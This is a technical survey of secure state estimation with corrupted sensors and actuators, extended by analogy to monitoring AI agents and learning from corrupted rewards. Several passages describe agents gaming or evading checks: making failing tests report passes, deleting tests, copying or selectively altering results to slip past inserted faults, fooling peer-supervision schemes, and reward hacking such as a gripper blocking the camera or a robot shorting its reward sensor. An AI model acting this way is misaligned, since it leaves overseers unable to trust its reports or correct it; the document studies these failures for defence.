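Suppose five thermometers are each accurate to within half a degree and two are corrupted. The system accepts any temperature that is within half a degree of at least three readings. At least one of those three is honest, so the accepted temperature is at most one degree from the truth. An opponent can cause a full degree of error. If the room is at 20 and the honest thermometers show 19.5, 20 and 20.5, the opponent sets the other two to 21. Both 20 and 21 are then within half a degree of three readings, so the system could accept either.

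Pajic, Weimer and colleagues (2014) studied moving systems with bounded noise of this kind in *Robustness of Attack-Resilient State Estimators*. According to Mishra and colleagues, this line of work gives sufficient conditions for distinguishing an attack on a few sensors from bounded noise, but doesn't guarantee the best possible estimate.

Mishra and colleagues assume noise that follows a bell curve, which has no upper limit, so they rely on averages. For each group of sensors, the reader averages the squared mismatches over a long window and compares the result with the level that noise alone would produce. The group passes if the excess is below a threshold. A group with a corrupted sensor may pass, but then the corruption can have done little harm to the estimate, because any group of n − f sensors contains at least n − 2f honest ones. These are enough to determine the state when the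 2f condition holds, so a wrong estimate would disagree with them and raise the average.

The researchers call an attack effective if it raises the average squared error by more than a chosen amount ε over what the same sensors would achieve without an attack. With a long enough window, their test detects effective attacks with a probability as close to 1 as the reader wishes, so the method comes within ε of the lowest average error that any reader can guarantee. They assume that the opponent knows the system and the noise statistics but can't foresee future noise. For a group of m sensors and a state of d numbers, the threshold η must satisfy

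η ≤ λε / (3d(m − f)).

Here λ measures the sensors' weakest response to a difference between two states. It is the smallest sum of squared readings that a difference of size one produces over d steps on any m − f sensors of the group. In the example of the five-sensor cart with the weak spring, if two sensors may be corrupted, the reader may have to rely on a single velocity sensor, for which λ is about 0.0000005, compared with about 0.38 for a position sensor. The threshold therefore has to be roughly 760,000 times lower than with five position sensors. Random errors in an average shrink only with the square root of the number of readings, so under this bound the window would have to be hundreds of billions of times longer.

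*Sparsity in control problems*, a survey (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), describes Lasso, a version of the convex method for noisy readings. Lasso estimates the state and the false shift on each sensor together. It minimises the squared mismatches that remain plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the shifts. The penalty makes it treat small mismatches as noise and only larger ones as attacks.

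The penalty biases the estimates. Suppose five thermometers show 19.6, 20.0, 20.4, 35 and 35 degrees, and the penalty is set so that a mismatch of up to 1.5 degrees counts as noise. Lasso estimates the temperature at 21 degrees and the shift in each of the two corrupted readings at 12.5 degrees, although the true values are 20 and 15. A smaller penalty brings the estimated temperature closer to the median, 20.4, but causes more correct readings to be mistaken for attacks.

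### Recent methods that update with each reading

The methods above collect readings over a window and then calculate the state. For a controller that must act at every step, it is better to update the estimate with each new reading. Ballotta and colleagues consider the theory for stored readings well established and the design of such online methods still an active area of research.

Much recent work assumes that each false shift stays constant, on the grounds that attacks often change more slowly than the system they target. The reader can then treat the n shifts as extra state numbers that never change. The number of corrupted sensors must still be limited, because a frictionless cart whose position sensors all read 40 metres too high will always give the same readings as a cart 40 metres further along the track with correct sensors. Ballotta and colleagues note that this kind of ambiguity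 arises whenever the rule of motion has an eigenvalue of 1, as it does in the 14-bus network.

Cerone and colleagues analysed two online methods of this type in 2026, according to the survey. Both reduce the mismatch with the latest reading, then move every estimated shift towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero. The first corrects its estimate by a small step in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest. The second solves a small system of equations at each step, so it needs fewer steps but more computing per step. A third approach, based on Bregman methods, avoids the bias that the penalty introduces. Researchers have proved that it converges only for systems whose behaviour is periodic. They have not yet fully analysed how any of these online methods behaves with noise.

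Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) account for noise and don't require the unknown signals to be constant. Their method estimates hidden inputs to a moving system, including false shifts in sensor readings. It alternates between a Kalman filter that also uses later readings to improve earlier estimates and a step that moves small inputs to zero. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of time steps, so long records are practical, but the method needs the whole record before it starts.

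Ballotta and colleagues consider it much harder to find the state without several rounds of measurements when an opponent can vary its false readings freely. Researchers are still studying whether online estimates remain stable under such attacks.

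## What can be known when half or more of the sensors can be corrupted

Once an opponent can corrupt half of a set of direct sensors, no method can guarantee a single correct answer from their readings alone. An estimator may still learn something if it has prior expectations about the values, knows that the opponent can't reach some of the sensors, or can disturb the system and watch how the readings respond. It may also settle for several possible answers or for only part of the state.

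### Falling back on prior knowledge

*Secure Estimation in the Presence of Integrity Attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2015) studies how best to estimate one number, such as a temperature, from n sensor readings when an attacker knows the true value and all the readings, and can change f of them. Each possible value has a known probability before any readings arrive, and there is a penalty for wrong estimates. The best estimator has the lowest average penalty under the most damaging attack.

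If f is less than n/2, the best estimate combines many smaller ones, one for each way of leaving out 2f sensors. With seven thermometers and f = 2, there are 35 smaller estimates, each based on three thermometers. If f is n/2 or more, the best estimate ignores every reading and uses only prior knowledge.

An example with four thermometers and f = 2 shows why. The reader expects about 20 degrees and considers any deviation upwards as likely as an equal deviation downwards. The room is at 22. The opponent picks two thermometers at random and sets them to 18, which is as far below 20 as 22 is above it. If the room had been at 18, the opponent would have set two thermometers to 22, and the same readings would have been just as likely. The reader therefore has to treat 18 and 22 as equally probable, and the estimate with the smallest average squared error is 20, which the reader would have chosen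 without any thermometers. The opponent can do this at any temperature, so no method can guarantee a smaller average squared error than prior knowledge gives.

*Resilient Detection in the Presence of Integrity Attacks* (2014) reaches the same result for yes-or-no questions. If one tank in ten leaks and the opponent controls two of four leak detectors, the best strategy is to answer "no leak" every time, which is wrong for one tank in ten. A training procedure that scored attempts this way would give every attempt the same reward, so it could not favour the better ones.

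Without prior knowledge, the error can be arbitrarily large. *Multi-dimensional state estimation in adversarial environment* proves that if removing 2f sensors can leave a system unobservable, the worst-case error is infinite whatever method the reader uses. In the example of the five-sensor cart, the opponent shifted two position sensors by 40 metres, but a shift of 40 kilometres would have worked equally well.

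These results apply when the reader must give a single answer. In the four-thermometer example, the readings are 22, 22, 18 and 18, so the room is at either 22 or 18. The best single estimate is 20, a temperature the reader can rule out.

### A list that contains the truth

The reader can instead list every candidate, meaning every state that explains the readings with at most f corrupted sensors. The truth is always on this list. With direct sensors and exact readings, the list is also short. At least n − f sensors must show a value for it to be a candidate, and each sensor shows only one value, so there can be at most n/(n − f) candidates. For ten thermometers, this gives:

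| Corrupted, at most | Sensors that must show a candidate | Most candidates possible |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |

Statisticians call a similar approach list-decodable learning. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) introduced it for data sets where only a share α of the entries is genuine and an opponent may have chosen the rest. When α is below one half, the opponent can invent groups of entries that look as convincing as the genuine group, so the goal is a list of roughly 1/α answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The paper also shows that a small amount of verified data can make the untrusted data useful again. In the same way, a trusted thermometer accurate to within five degrees is enough to choose between candidates of 20 and 35.

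In a moving system, the list of possible states is finite if the system is f-sparse observable, because each group of n − f sensors fits at most one state. The cart with three position sensors and two velocity sensors meets this condition for f = 2. If the cart starts at 10 metres and the opponent makes two position sensors give readings consistent with starts at 50 and 90 metres, the list contains all three starting points. With f = 3, the opponent can corrupt every position sensor, and the cart could be anywhere.

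Niazi, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors*, extend the idea to noisy readings. Their method keeps a set of possible states and updates it at every step:

1. It uses the rule of motion to work out every state the system could have reached from the previous set.
2. For each sensor, it keeps the states that could have produced that sensor's reading.
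3. For each group of sensors large enough to determine the state, it keeps the states on which the whole group agrees.
4. It combines the results for all the groups into the new set.

In one example, three sensors each measure the same number to within 0.1. The rule of motion limits the number to between −20 and 20, and its true value is 4. The opponent makes two sensors show about −6. The method gives two possible ranges for the number, −6.12 to −5.9 and 3.83 to 4.03. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong one. If the system is dangerous only above 10, it is certain to be safe whichever range is right.

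The set contains the true state even if the opponent corrupts all but one sensor and changes which ones at every step. The guarantee requires a known starting set, known limits on the noise, and uncorrupted sensors that can determine the state without the others. The rule of motion also restricts the opponent. In the example, the method would discard a reading of 500 because it is outside the possible range.

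The last requirement can be hard to meet in practice. Niazi and colleagues simulated a three-storey building in an earthquake, with one sensor unit on each floor. In theory, each unit alone can determine how the whole building moves, so two of the three could be corrupted. But a single unit barely responds to some differences in the building's state, so they required two units to agree, which meant that only one could be corrupted.

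An opponent whose false readings remain plausible can also make the number of separate ranges grow with every step. Merging overlapping ranges limits this growth but makes the set less precise. The analysis of the set's long-run stability covers only the case where fewer than half of the sensors are corrupted. With half or more corrupted, the set still contains the truth but may become too large to be useful.

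### Acting on the whole list

A list can be enough for a decision. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, studies a mobile phone network in which a learned program moves traffic between cells, the areas that the network's antennas serve. Nobody has verified this program, so a monitor watches the load on each cell and hands control to a simple, verified fallback program when a cell approaches overload. The opponent can falsify some of the readings that the monitor uses and can also influence the learned program. Al-Eryani simulated one attack against monitors that respond differently to a list of candidates:

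| When the monitor switches to the fallback | Largest deviation from the target load (overload = 1) | Step of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| When one candidate, which the opponent gets to select, is near overload | 52.9 | Never |
| When the candidates disagree | 0.23 | 5 |
| When any candidate is near overload | 0.58 | 13 |

The last monitor can't miss a real overload, because the truth is always on its list. Al-Eryani proves that this needs no condition on the sensors if the noise is bounded. But the opponent can force the switch whenever it likes, so the network loses the benefit of the learned program. Marzullo's relief valve has the same weakness. In Al-Eryani's analysis, the 2f condition is therefore what lets the network keep using the learned program safely.

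### A claim of exact recovery

In *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (April 2025), Liu argues that one can recover a system's exact state, rather than a list of possible states, even when more than half of the sensors are corrupted, as long as the system is f-sparse observable. (This is not the Liu who studied false data in power grids.) Fawzi and colleagues had proved that 2f-sparse observability is necessary, a condition Liu calls too conservative.

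Liu's first theorem proves only that the true state is on the list of candidates. Recovery, by Liu's own definition, requires a rule that returns the true state whatever the attack. Liu concedes that the reader can't pick out the truth if only one entry on the list is right, and offers two ways to choose:

- **Looking for repeated values.** The reader calculates the state from many small groups of sensors and accepts the value that comes up most often. In one simulation, four of six sensors were corrupted and each group was a single sensor. The two honest sensors gave the same state and the four corrupted ones gave four different states, so the reader chose correctly.
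- **Checking the rule of motion.** The reader follows each candidate over time and drops those that move in a way the system can't. This worked in a simulation with five of six sensors corrupted.

Both methods succeed only if the corrupted sensors don't agree on a false but possible state. Because of this extra condition, the claim doesn't contradict the proof of impossibility. Liu's simulated opponent is like the one that set two of four thermometers to different values, 35 and 50.

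Liu argues that an opponent would find it very hard to defeat either method, because it would need exact knowledge of the system and the ability to solve for suitable false readings. The theory of corrupted sensors assumes an opponent with that knowledge. But in one of Liu's own examples, a very simple attack is enough. The system amounts to a cart that starts at 1 metre and moves 2 metres per step. One sensor shows its position, another the position it will reach after one step, and a third the position after two steps. The attack adds 3 to every reading of the first sensor and 2 to every reading of the third. Taken separately, the sensors now give starting points of 4, 1 and 3 metres, all with the correct velocity. All three candidates always fit the rule of motion, so the second method never eliminates any of them. The first method doesn't apply, because it needs at least two honest sensors.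 An opponent needs no knowledge of the cart to add a constant, and a badly calibrated sensor would have the same effect.

Liu also states that looking for repeated values can't fail when more than half of the groups contain only honest sensors. This condition is never met when half or more of the sensors are corrupted, because at least as many groups then contain only corrupted sensors as contain only honest ones.

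Liu's methods may be useful against independent breakdowns, which rarely produce matching errors. They are much less suited to pass/fail tests. Such a test has only one possible wrong result, so if an agent makes several failing tests report a pass, the false results all match.

### Knowing which sensors the opponent can reach

The limit of one half assumes that the opponent may have corrupted any f sensors, but the reader often knows more than that. Suppose that three of five thermometers share a network, the other two each have their own, and the opponent can break into only one network. The three on the shared network show 35, and the other two show 20. If the room were at 35, the opponent would have had to corrupt both of the separate thermometers, which would require breaking into two networks. The room must therefore be at 20, although most thermometers show 35.

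Hirt and Maurer developed this idea for groups of computers that calculate a joint result. They replaced the number f with a list of the sets of computers that an opponent could corrupt, now usually called an adversary structure. They proved that if corrupted computers may do anything and the protocol must never fail, a general solution exists exactly when no three sets on the list together include every computer. If the list consists of all groups of f computers, this condition is the 3f + 1 bound.

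For direct sensors with one trusted reader, the matching condition is that no two sets on the list together include every sensor. If two sets did, the sensors in the first could report 35 while the rest reported 20. The reader could not tell whether the room was at 20 with the first set corrupted or at 35 with the second set corrupted. If no two sets cover every sensor, any two explanations of the readings share at least one honest sensor, so they must give the same temperature. With partial sensors, the sensors outside any two sets must together determine the state.

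The simplest list contains one set, the sensors the opponent can reach. If the sensors outside that set determine the state, the reader can ignore those inside it, no matter how many are corrupted. For example, one trusted thermometer is enough to measure a room's temperature, however many others the opponent controls.

Trusted sensors can also help when they don't determine the whole state. Suppose one room has a single thermometer and another has five. The opponent can falsify the first room's temperature by corrupting its only thermometer, so the system tolerates no corrupted sensors. If that thermometer is trusted, the system tolerates two, because the opponent would have to corrupt three of the five in the other room. In general, with f corrupted sensors, two states can be confused only if they give the same readings on every trusted sensor and differ on at most 2f of the others.

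Al-Eryani's simulated network illustrates both cases. It has six cells in a ring. Phones report on the load in each cell, which gives six readings that an opponent with enough phones could shape. Counters inside the base stations also measure load, and he assumes that phone users can't forge them. He calculated how many corrupted readings the monitor could tolerate, first if any reading might be false and then if only the phone reports might be:

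| Trusted counters | Tolerated if any reading may be corrupted | Tolerated if only phone reports may be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

The first row follows from the two counters being in opposite cells. The cells are numbered 1 to 6 around the ring, with counters in cells 1 and 4. If cells 2 and 3 are above their target load and cells 5 and 6 are below it by the same amount, cells 1 and 4 each have one neighbour above target and one below. The two effects cancel, so the counters never register the imbalance. It shows only in the phone reports from the other four cells, so an opponent that controls two of those reports can create a tie. A third counter in any other cell would detect this pattern, and with three counters the system can tolerate corruption of all six phone reports.

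Where sensors are placed can matter more than how many there are. Al-Eryani found that if any reading may be corrupted, two counters in neighbouring cells tolerate two false readings, while two in opposite cells tolerate one. In this ring, every pattern of load shows up on at least one of two neighbouring counters, so the pair would also make all six phone reports unnecessary. He warns that a different network could favour a different arrangement.

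The paper is a single-author preprint that uses a simplified, linear model of a real network. He says the mechanisms should carry over to other networks, but the exact numbers may not. The results for the ring are still easy to confirm by hand from the 2f condition.

He also tested how much the tolerance depends on knowing the system precisely by estimating the ring's rule of motion from 400 samples, with an error of about 0.14%. The standard check then gave a tolerance of three with two counters, although the true figure is one. The small errors had broken the symmetry that hides the pattern, so the counters in the estimated model responded to it very slightly. He got the correct figure by counting a pattern as visible only if the response to it exceeded a minimum size. As with the cart on a weak spring, a response too small to measure doesn't protect the reader.

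Reach can also be partial. A phone user may be able to shift a reading slightly but not set it to any value. Al-Eryani finds that his monitor still works when the opponent can shift every phone report by up to about 13% of the distance from the target load to overload, but fails when the shift can be as large as the full distance.

Knowing which sensors an opponent can reach helps only if that knowledge is correct. Someone who trusts one thermometer out of five tolerates any corruption of the other four, but gets the wrong answer if the opponent reaches the trusted one. Taking the majority reading tolerates corruption of any two, and doesn't require knowing which two are most exposed.

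### Asking for less than the whole state

The reader can sometimes recover part of the state even when the full state can't be recovered. Once two of the cart's five sensors are corrupted, the reader can no longer be certain of its position but can still be certain of its velocity. A quantity is functionally observable if uncorrupted readings determine it, even if they don't determine the rest of the state. The reader can recover such a quantity despite f corrupted sensors only if any two states that give it different values also give different uncorrupted readings on more than 2f sensors. Two states that give it the same value don't have to differ on any sensor.

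In the ring with two opposite counters, the full state can be recovered despite one corrupted reading, and the network's total load can be recovered despite three. The hidden pattern adds as much load to two cells as it takes from two others, so it doesn't affect the total. A change in the total eventually affects all eight readings, which is more than twice the three that can be corrupted.

Al-Eryani also finds a tolerance of two for whether one particular cell is overloaded. By the same counting, this holds for the two cells with counters, because the hidden pattern leaves their load unchanged, but the tolerance is still one for any other cell. He repeated the comparison on 32 networks of three types. Asking only about total load raised the tolerance in 78% of them, with a median gain of four readings, but made no difference in networks arranged as a one-way chain.

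The same reasoning applies to the suite of 200 software tests in which only three depend on the bug. If the program no longer starts, all 200 tests should fail, so a majority vote can detect this even if up to 99 results are corrupted. Only three tests show whether the bug is fixed, so a majority vote among them tolerates only one corrupted result.

### Sending a secret signal

A reader who can act on the system can also use physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. The system responds to the signal, so honest readings carry a trace of it, but false readings that the opponent recorded earlier or made up without knowing the signal don't.

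For example, the controller could push the cart slightly forwards or backwards at each step, depending on a coin toss. An opponent that replaces all five sensors' readings with yesterday's recording has one chance in 1,024 of matching ten coin tosses. The reader can therefore detect the attack even though every sensor is corrupted, which no method based on comparing the sensors can do.

Al-Eryani traces this line of work to Mo and Sinopoli, and points out that it needs a command channel that the monitor controls. A monitor that only reads measurements can't use it. The method also has several other limits:

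- The signal disturbs the system, and a smaller signal takes longer to find among the noise.
- It shows that readings are false without revealing the true state.
- An opponent that learns the signal and knows the rule of motion can calculate the right response and include it in its false readings.
- An opponent that can see the live readings doesn't need to learn the signal. If it adds 40 metres to the true position, the false reading still moves with every push.

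Because of the last limit, watermarking doesn't weaken the 2f condition, which already allows for known commands. Watermarking works only against opponents who must replace readings without access to the live readings or the watermark signal.

Developers could do something similar with software by secretly inserting a known fault and checking whether it shows up in the test results. This would catch an agent that copies old test results, but not one that runs the tests and changes only the results that concern its own work.

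### When every sensor is reachable

Al-Eryani applies his argument to systems in which several AI agents supervise one another. One proposal scores each agent by how well its reports match what the other agents expect. He built and tested a version with five agents. When one agent gave a wrong report, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When an opponent falsified the readings the agents relied on, every agent honestly reported what it had seen, and no score fell below 0.48. Meanwhile, the network's load reached 35 times the distance from target to overload.

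He concludes that a monitor has a tolerance of zero if the opponent can reach every message it reads. The 2f condition can give a higher number, but only by assuming a limit on how many reports the opponent corrupts. Without any counters, the ring's six phone reports would still meet the condition for tolerating one false report, because every pattern of load shows on at least four of them. But an opponent that can reach all six has no reason to stop at one if nothing limits how many it corrupts.

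The tolerable number of corrupted sensors is therefore zero when the opponent can corrupt every sensor and nothing else restricts it. The opponent can make the readings match any state, so they can't rule any state out. Adding more sensors that the opponent can corrupt doesn't change this. In the Countdown experiment, four more checkers in files that the model could edit would have added nothing to the researchers' one trusted check.

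## When the agent also changes the thing being measured

An opponent that can act on the system being measured can mislead a reader without corrupting any sensor. The bounds so far allow for false readings but assume that the system follows a rule the reader knows. An agent's job is to change things, so it may break that rule, and the reader may not know what it has done.

Two tanks hold 10 units of water each, and ten sensors measure the total. If the agent pumps 5 units from the first tank to the second, all ten sensors still correctly read 20. Adding more of these sensors would not reveal the transfer, because moving water between the tanks doesn't change the total.

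One level sensor on either tank would reveal the transfer. If it shows 5 in the first tank, the second must hold 15. Even before the agent acted, the ten sensors didn't show how the water was divided. The reader knew the split only from the starting levels and the rule that water stays where it is, which the agent broke by moving water between the tanks.

If the system has only one level sensor and the agent can corrupt it, the agent can hide a transfer with a single false reading. With three level sensors, on either tank, the system can tolerate one corrupted sensor. A transfer changes the readings of those three sensors but not of the ten others, so the ten don't increase the number of corrupted sensors it can tolerate.

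### Unknown inputs

An actuator is a device that acts on a system, such as a pump or a motor. To include actuators, control theorists add a term to the rule of motion:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B(u(t) + w(t))

The equation for the readings doesn't change. The matrix B describes how each actuator moves the state. The reader knows the commands u(t) but not w(t), which is whatever the opponent adds to them. w(t) is zero for every actuator the opponent doesn't control, and can be anything for the others. A term like w(t) is called an unknown input.

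When the opponent's inputs are unknown, it is no longer enough for the reader to recover the state at one moment. Fawzi and colleagues point out that calculating the later states also requires those inputs, so they ask for the state at every step.

The matching condition is strong observability, which Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019), in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, take from earlier work on unknown inputs. A system is strongly observable if its uncorrupted readings determine its starting state whatever the inputs were. An equivalent test for a linear system is that the readings can stay at zero forever only if the starting state was zero. Ordinary observability is the same test with no inputs. Shoukry and Tabuada note that corrupted sensors fit the same framework, as unknown inputs that affect the readings but not the state.

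The cart on a track shows the difference between the two conditions. Suppose an agent can push the cart without the reader's knowledge, and an uncorrupted position sensor shows 10, 13 and 17 metres. The cart's velocity was 3 metres per step and then 4, so something pushed it. The position readings still determine the state, but the reader learns each velocity one step late, because calculating it requires the next position.

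A velocity sensor does worse. With the weak spring from the earlier example, one such sensor could in theory determine the whole state. But an agent can hold the cart still at 10 metres by adding 0.01 to its velocity at every step, which cancels the spring. The sensor then always reads zero, as it would for an untouched cart resting at the start of the track. So with the spring, the cart is observable from its velocity but not strongly observable.

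### Attacks that leave no trace

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, call an attack undetectable if the system could have produced the same readings from some starting state with no attack at all. Their attacker can interfere with the state as well as the readings, and knows the system and its full state at all times. For the step-by-step model used here, their condition is that an undetectable attack exists exactly when there are a number s, a nonzero state x and an attack g with

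(sI − A) x = B g and C x + D g = 0.

B and D now describe how the attacker's inputs enter the state and the readings. If the attacker applies g, sg, s²g and so on, the state goes through x, sx, s²x, and every reading stays at zero. Because the model is linear, the attacker can add this hidden motion to any ordinary motion without changing any reading. Control theorists call s an invariant zero of the system. For the cart on the spring, s is 1, x is the cart at rest at 10 metres, and g is the push of 0.01. If s is larger than 1, the hidden motion grows at every step.

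One of their examples is a theft of water from a simulated town network with two reservoirs, three tanks and seven pressure sensors. The thief draws water from one reservoir, adjusts a pump to make up for the lost pressure so that the rest of the network is undisturbed, and falsifies one sensor. The theft remains undetected. A majority vote doesn't help, because the other six sensors correctly report normal pressure.

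Checking one round of readings at a time can't detect interference with the system's motion, since the altered state is still a possible state. The secret signals used in physical watermarking don't help against the worst attacks either. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an attacker can design an undetectable attack without knowing the signal, because the effects of the signal and the attack add together. In the tank example, the reader could pump water back and forth at random, and the total would be 20 whether or not the agent had moved 5 units.

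Whether an attack can be detected depends heavily on where the sensors are. In a simulated power grid with three generators, Pasqualetti and colleagues let an attacker change the loads at two points. Two sensors measured the rotor angle and frequency of the first generator. The attacker made the other two generators unstable while the first ran normally, so neither sensor showed the attack. The researchers explain this with a graph of which quantities in the network affect which. If whoever reads the sensors knows the starting state, then for almost all values of the network's parameters, every attack is detectable exactly when each of the attacker's inputs has its own route to a sensor, sharing no intermediate point with the others. The simulated grid failed this condition because both inputs had to pass through the first generator.

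Replacing the frequency sensor with one elsewhere in the grid, while keeping the angle sensor, gave each input a separate path to a sensor. Some attacks could still stay hidden from anyone reading the sensors without knowing the starting state, but the reported invariant zeros imply that the motions these attacks cause die away.

The tanks show why "almost all" matters. The pump has a route to the total sensors through each tank, so the graph suggests that those sensors should register a transfer. They don't, because water is conserved and the two effects cancel exactly. Such a cancellation would be very unlikely in a system with randomly chosen numbers.

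### Counting sensors and actuators together

Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2017), in *An SMT-Based Approach to Secure State Estimation under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, introduced sparse strong observability to cover opponents who corrupt some sensors and some actuators. The full version of 2019 contains the proof. If the opponent controls at most f sensors and r actuators, the reader can recover the state exactly when the system stays strongly observable after the removal of any 2f sensors, with any 2r actuators treated as unknown inputs. Together with Pasqualetti and colleagues' condition for detection, this gives a direct comparison with the sensor-only case:

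| What the reader wants | Opponent corrupts up to f sensors | Opponent also controls up to r actuators |
|---|---|---|
| To notice an attack | Observable after removing any f sensors | Strongly observable after removing any f sensors, with any r actuators unknown |
| To recover the state | Observable after removing any 2f sensors | Strongly observable after removing any 2f sensors, with any 2r actuators unknown |

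The number of actuators doubles for the same reason as the number of sensors. Two explanations of the same readings may involve different sets of r corrupted actuators, so the difference between them can involve 2r. Suppose some nonzero state, driven by inputs on 2r actuators, affects only 2f sensors. In the first case, the system is in that state, with the reader's own commands supplying half of the inputs and the opponent supplying the other half. In the second, the system is at zero and the opponent cancels the reader's commands. If the opponent falsifies half of the affected sensors in the first case and the other half in the second, the readings match.

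A reader who knows which actuators the agent can use only has to treat those as unknown inputs, because every possible explanation involves the same ones. Developers often know which tools they have given an agent, so this case is more relevant to them. The 2f for sensors still applies unless they also know which sensors the agent can reach.

With an unknown push, the five-sensor cart with the spring can tolerate only one corrupted sensor instead of two. Removing any two sensors leaves at least one position sensor, which is enough, but removing four may leave only a velocity sensor, which can't distinguish a cart held at 10 metres from one at the start of the track.

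A system can tolerate corrupted sensors only if they make up fewer than half of the total, but there is no such general limit for actuators. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues note that some systems can tolerate an opponent who controls every actuator. The cart is an example, because a position sensor determines its state however hard anyone pushes it. Fawzi and colleagues count attacked sensors and actuators together and prove that, for almost all systems, the most the reader can correct is the largest whole number below n/2, the same as for sensors alone. This is weak evidence about any particular system, for the same reason as before.

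Their simulations on the 14-bus power network gave a similar result. They attacked the mechanical power supplied to up to five generators, along with some of the sensors. The method's success rate depended on the number of attacked sensors and hardly at all on the number of attacked generators. This is probably because the sensors determine the generators' angles at every step, and successive angles give the frequencies, much as positions give the cart's velocity. In a randomly generated system with ten sensors and ten actuators, however, the method tolerated fewer attacked sensors as more actuators were attacked. The attacks were random, as in their other tests, so neither result establishes a guarantee.

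Knowing a system's state also doesn't guarantee being able to control it. Fawzi and colleagues limit their control results to corrupted sensors, because in general no rule can bring the system to rest when an opponent controls actuators.

### True readings of an arranged scene

A camera can have the same weakness as the sensors on the tanks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training agents on people's judgments instead of a reward written by programmers. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. OpenAI's own account of the work, *learning from human preferences*, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

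Nobody had tampered with the camera, and the picture accurately recorded the scene. If the camera had signed its images, the signatures would have been valid. Al-Eryani describes the same problem in mobile networks, where a phone can truthfully report poor conditions that its owner deliberately caused, and the report passes every cryptographic check.

The theory of observability covers the gripper case. A gripper around the object and a gripper in front of it are two states that look nearly the same from one camera, which doesn't measure depth directly, so the reader can't tell them apart even when f is 0. Ten cameras in the same place wouldn't help, just as ten sensors on the total wouldn't, but one camera at the side would help in the way a level sensor on a tank does. To fix the problem, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. In the model, this changed what the camera's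 reading depended on without adding a camera. Checking the 2f condition would also have revealed the problem, but only if the state included depth.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, formally distinguish two ways an agent can influence a reading. Some actions affect the reading only by changing the state. Others change what the reading shows for a given state, which they call wireheading when the agent does it to gain reward. They cite the gripper as an example of reward hacking more broadly, and their formal definition puts it in the first group, along with a real grasp, since the picture changes only because the gripper has moved.

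Whether an agent's interference counts as an unknown input or a corrupted sensor depends on what the designer includes in the state. Suppose the robot had turned the camera towards a photograph of a successful grasp. This is an unknown input if the camera's direction is part of the state; otherwise, the camera is a corrupted sensor. Treating it as corrupted is safer for a designer who can't list everything an agent might do to the camera, because the theory already allows a corrupted sensor to show anything.

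### A known state that nobody wanted

Even complete knowledge of the state doesn't guarantee a correct reward. Suppose both tanks have level sensors and the training program gives a high reward whenever the second tank holds at least 15 units. The designers assume the agent will fill it from a well, but the agent drains the first tank into it instead. The sensors correctly show 5 and 15, and the system is strongly observable, but the observed reward is high for an outcome the designers didn't want.

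All the conditions in this section hold. Strong observability guarantees that the readings determine x. The observed reward is a function of x that the designers chose, and the theory doesn't cover whether that function agrees with the true reward. A person who looks at the sensor on the first tank can see the mistake, but the sensor doesn't affect the reward unless the designers rewrite the function to use it.

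In Al-Eryani's network the same gap does no harm. If an attacker's phones create a real overload, the monitor reads the true load and hands control to the fallback program. It doesn't have to identify who caused the overload, because the operators want to prevent overload whatever its cause. His results on corrupted readings therefore don't cover these attackers, whom he considers already contained.

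Software agents can fail in each of these ways. An agent that deletes a failing test has corrupted a sensor. If it instead writes code that handles only the inputs in the tests, every sensor still reports correctly, because the program does pass. The program's behaviour on other inputs is part of the state that the tests don't measure, so tests on other inputs would expose the failure. But if the designers described the wrong behaviour, a program can follow their description on every possible input, pass every test derived from it, and still not be what they wanted.

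## Learning what is wanted from corrupted rewards

An observed reward can be false because the agent corrupted a sensor, because it arranged what the sensor detected, or because the designers wrote the wrong rule. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats these cases as one problem and extends the majority bound to reinforcement learning. In one of its examples, a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. In another, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

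### States, rewards and corruption

In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only the observed reward, which a corruption function computes from the true one. In an honest state the function leaves the reward unchanged, while in the shower it turns every true reward into 1. The function stays the same over time, so a corrupt state gives the same false reward on every visit, and averaging over many visits doesn't remove the error.

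A policy is a rule that picks the next action from what the agent has seen so far. Its regret in a given world is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for that world. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the worlds the agent might be in, so a low value is the same kind of guarantee as tolerating f corrupted sensors.

Suppose that any corruption is possible, and that the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Both rewards may be accurate, or they may be swapped. A robot that always showers loses 1 per step if they are swapped, and one that stays in the kitchen loses 1 per step if they are accurate. If it chooses between the rooms by a coin toss at every step, it loses 0.5 per step on average in either case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

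Everitt and colleagues use a version of the two-worlds argument to prove that, without assumptions limiting the true rewards or their corruption, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. For every world, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. A policy behaves identically in both worlds, so its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, which gives the bound.

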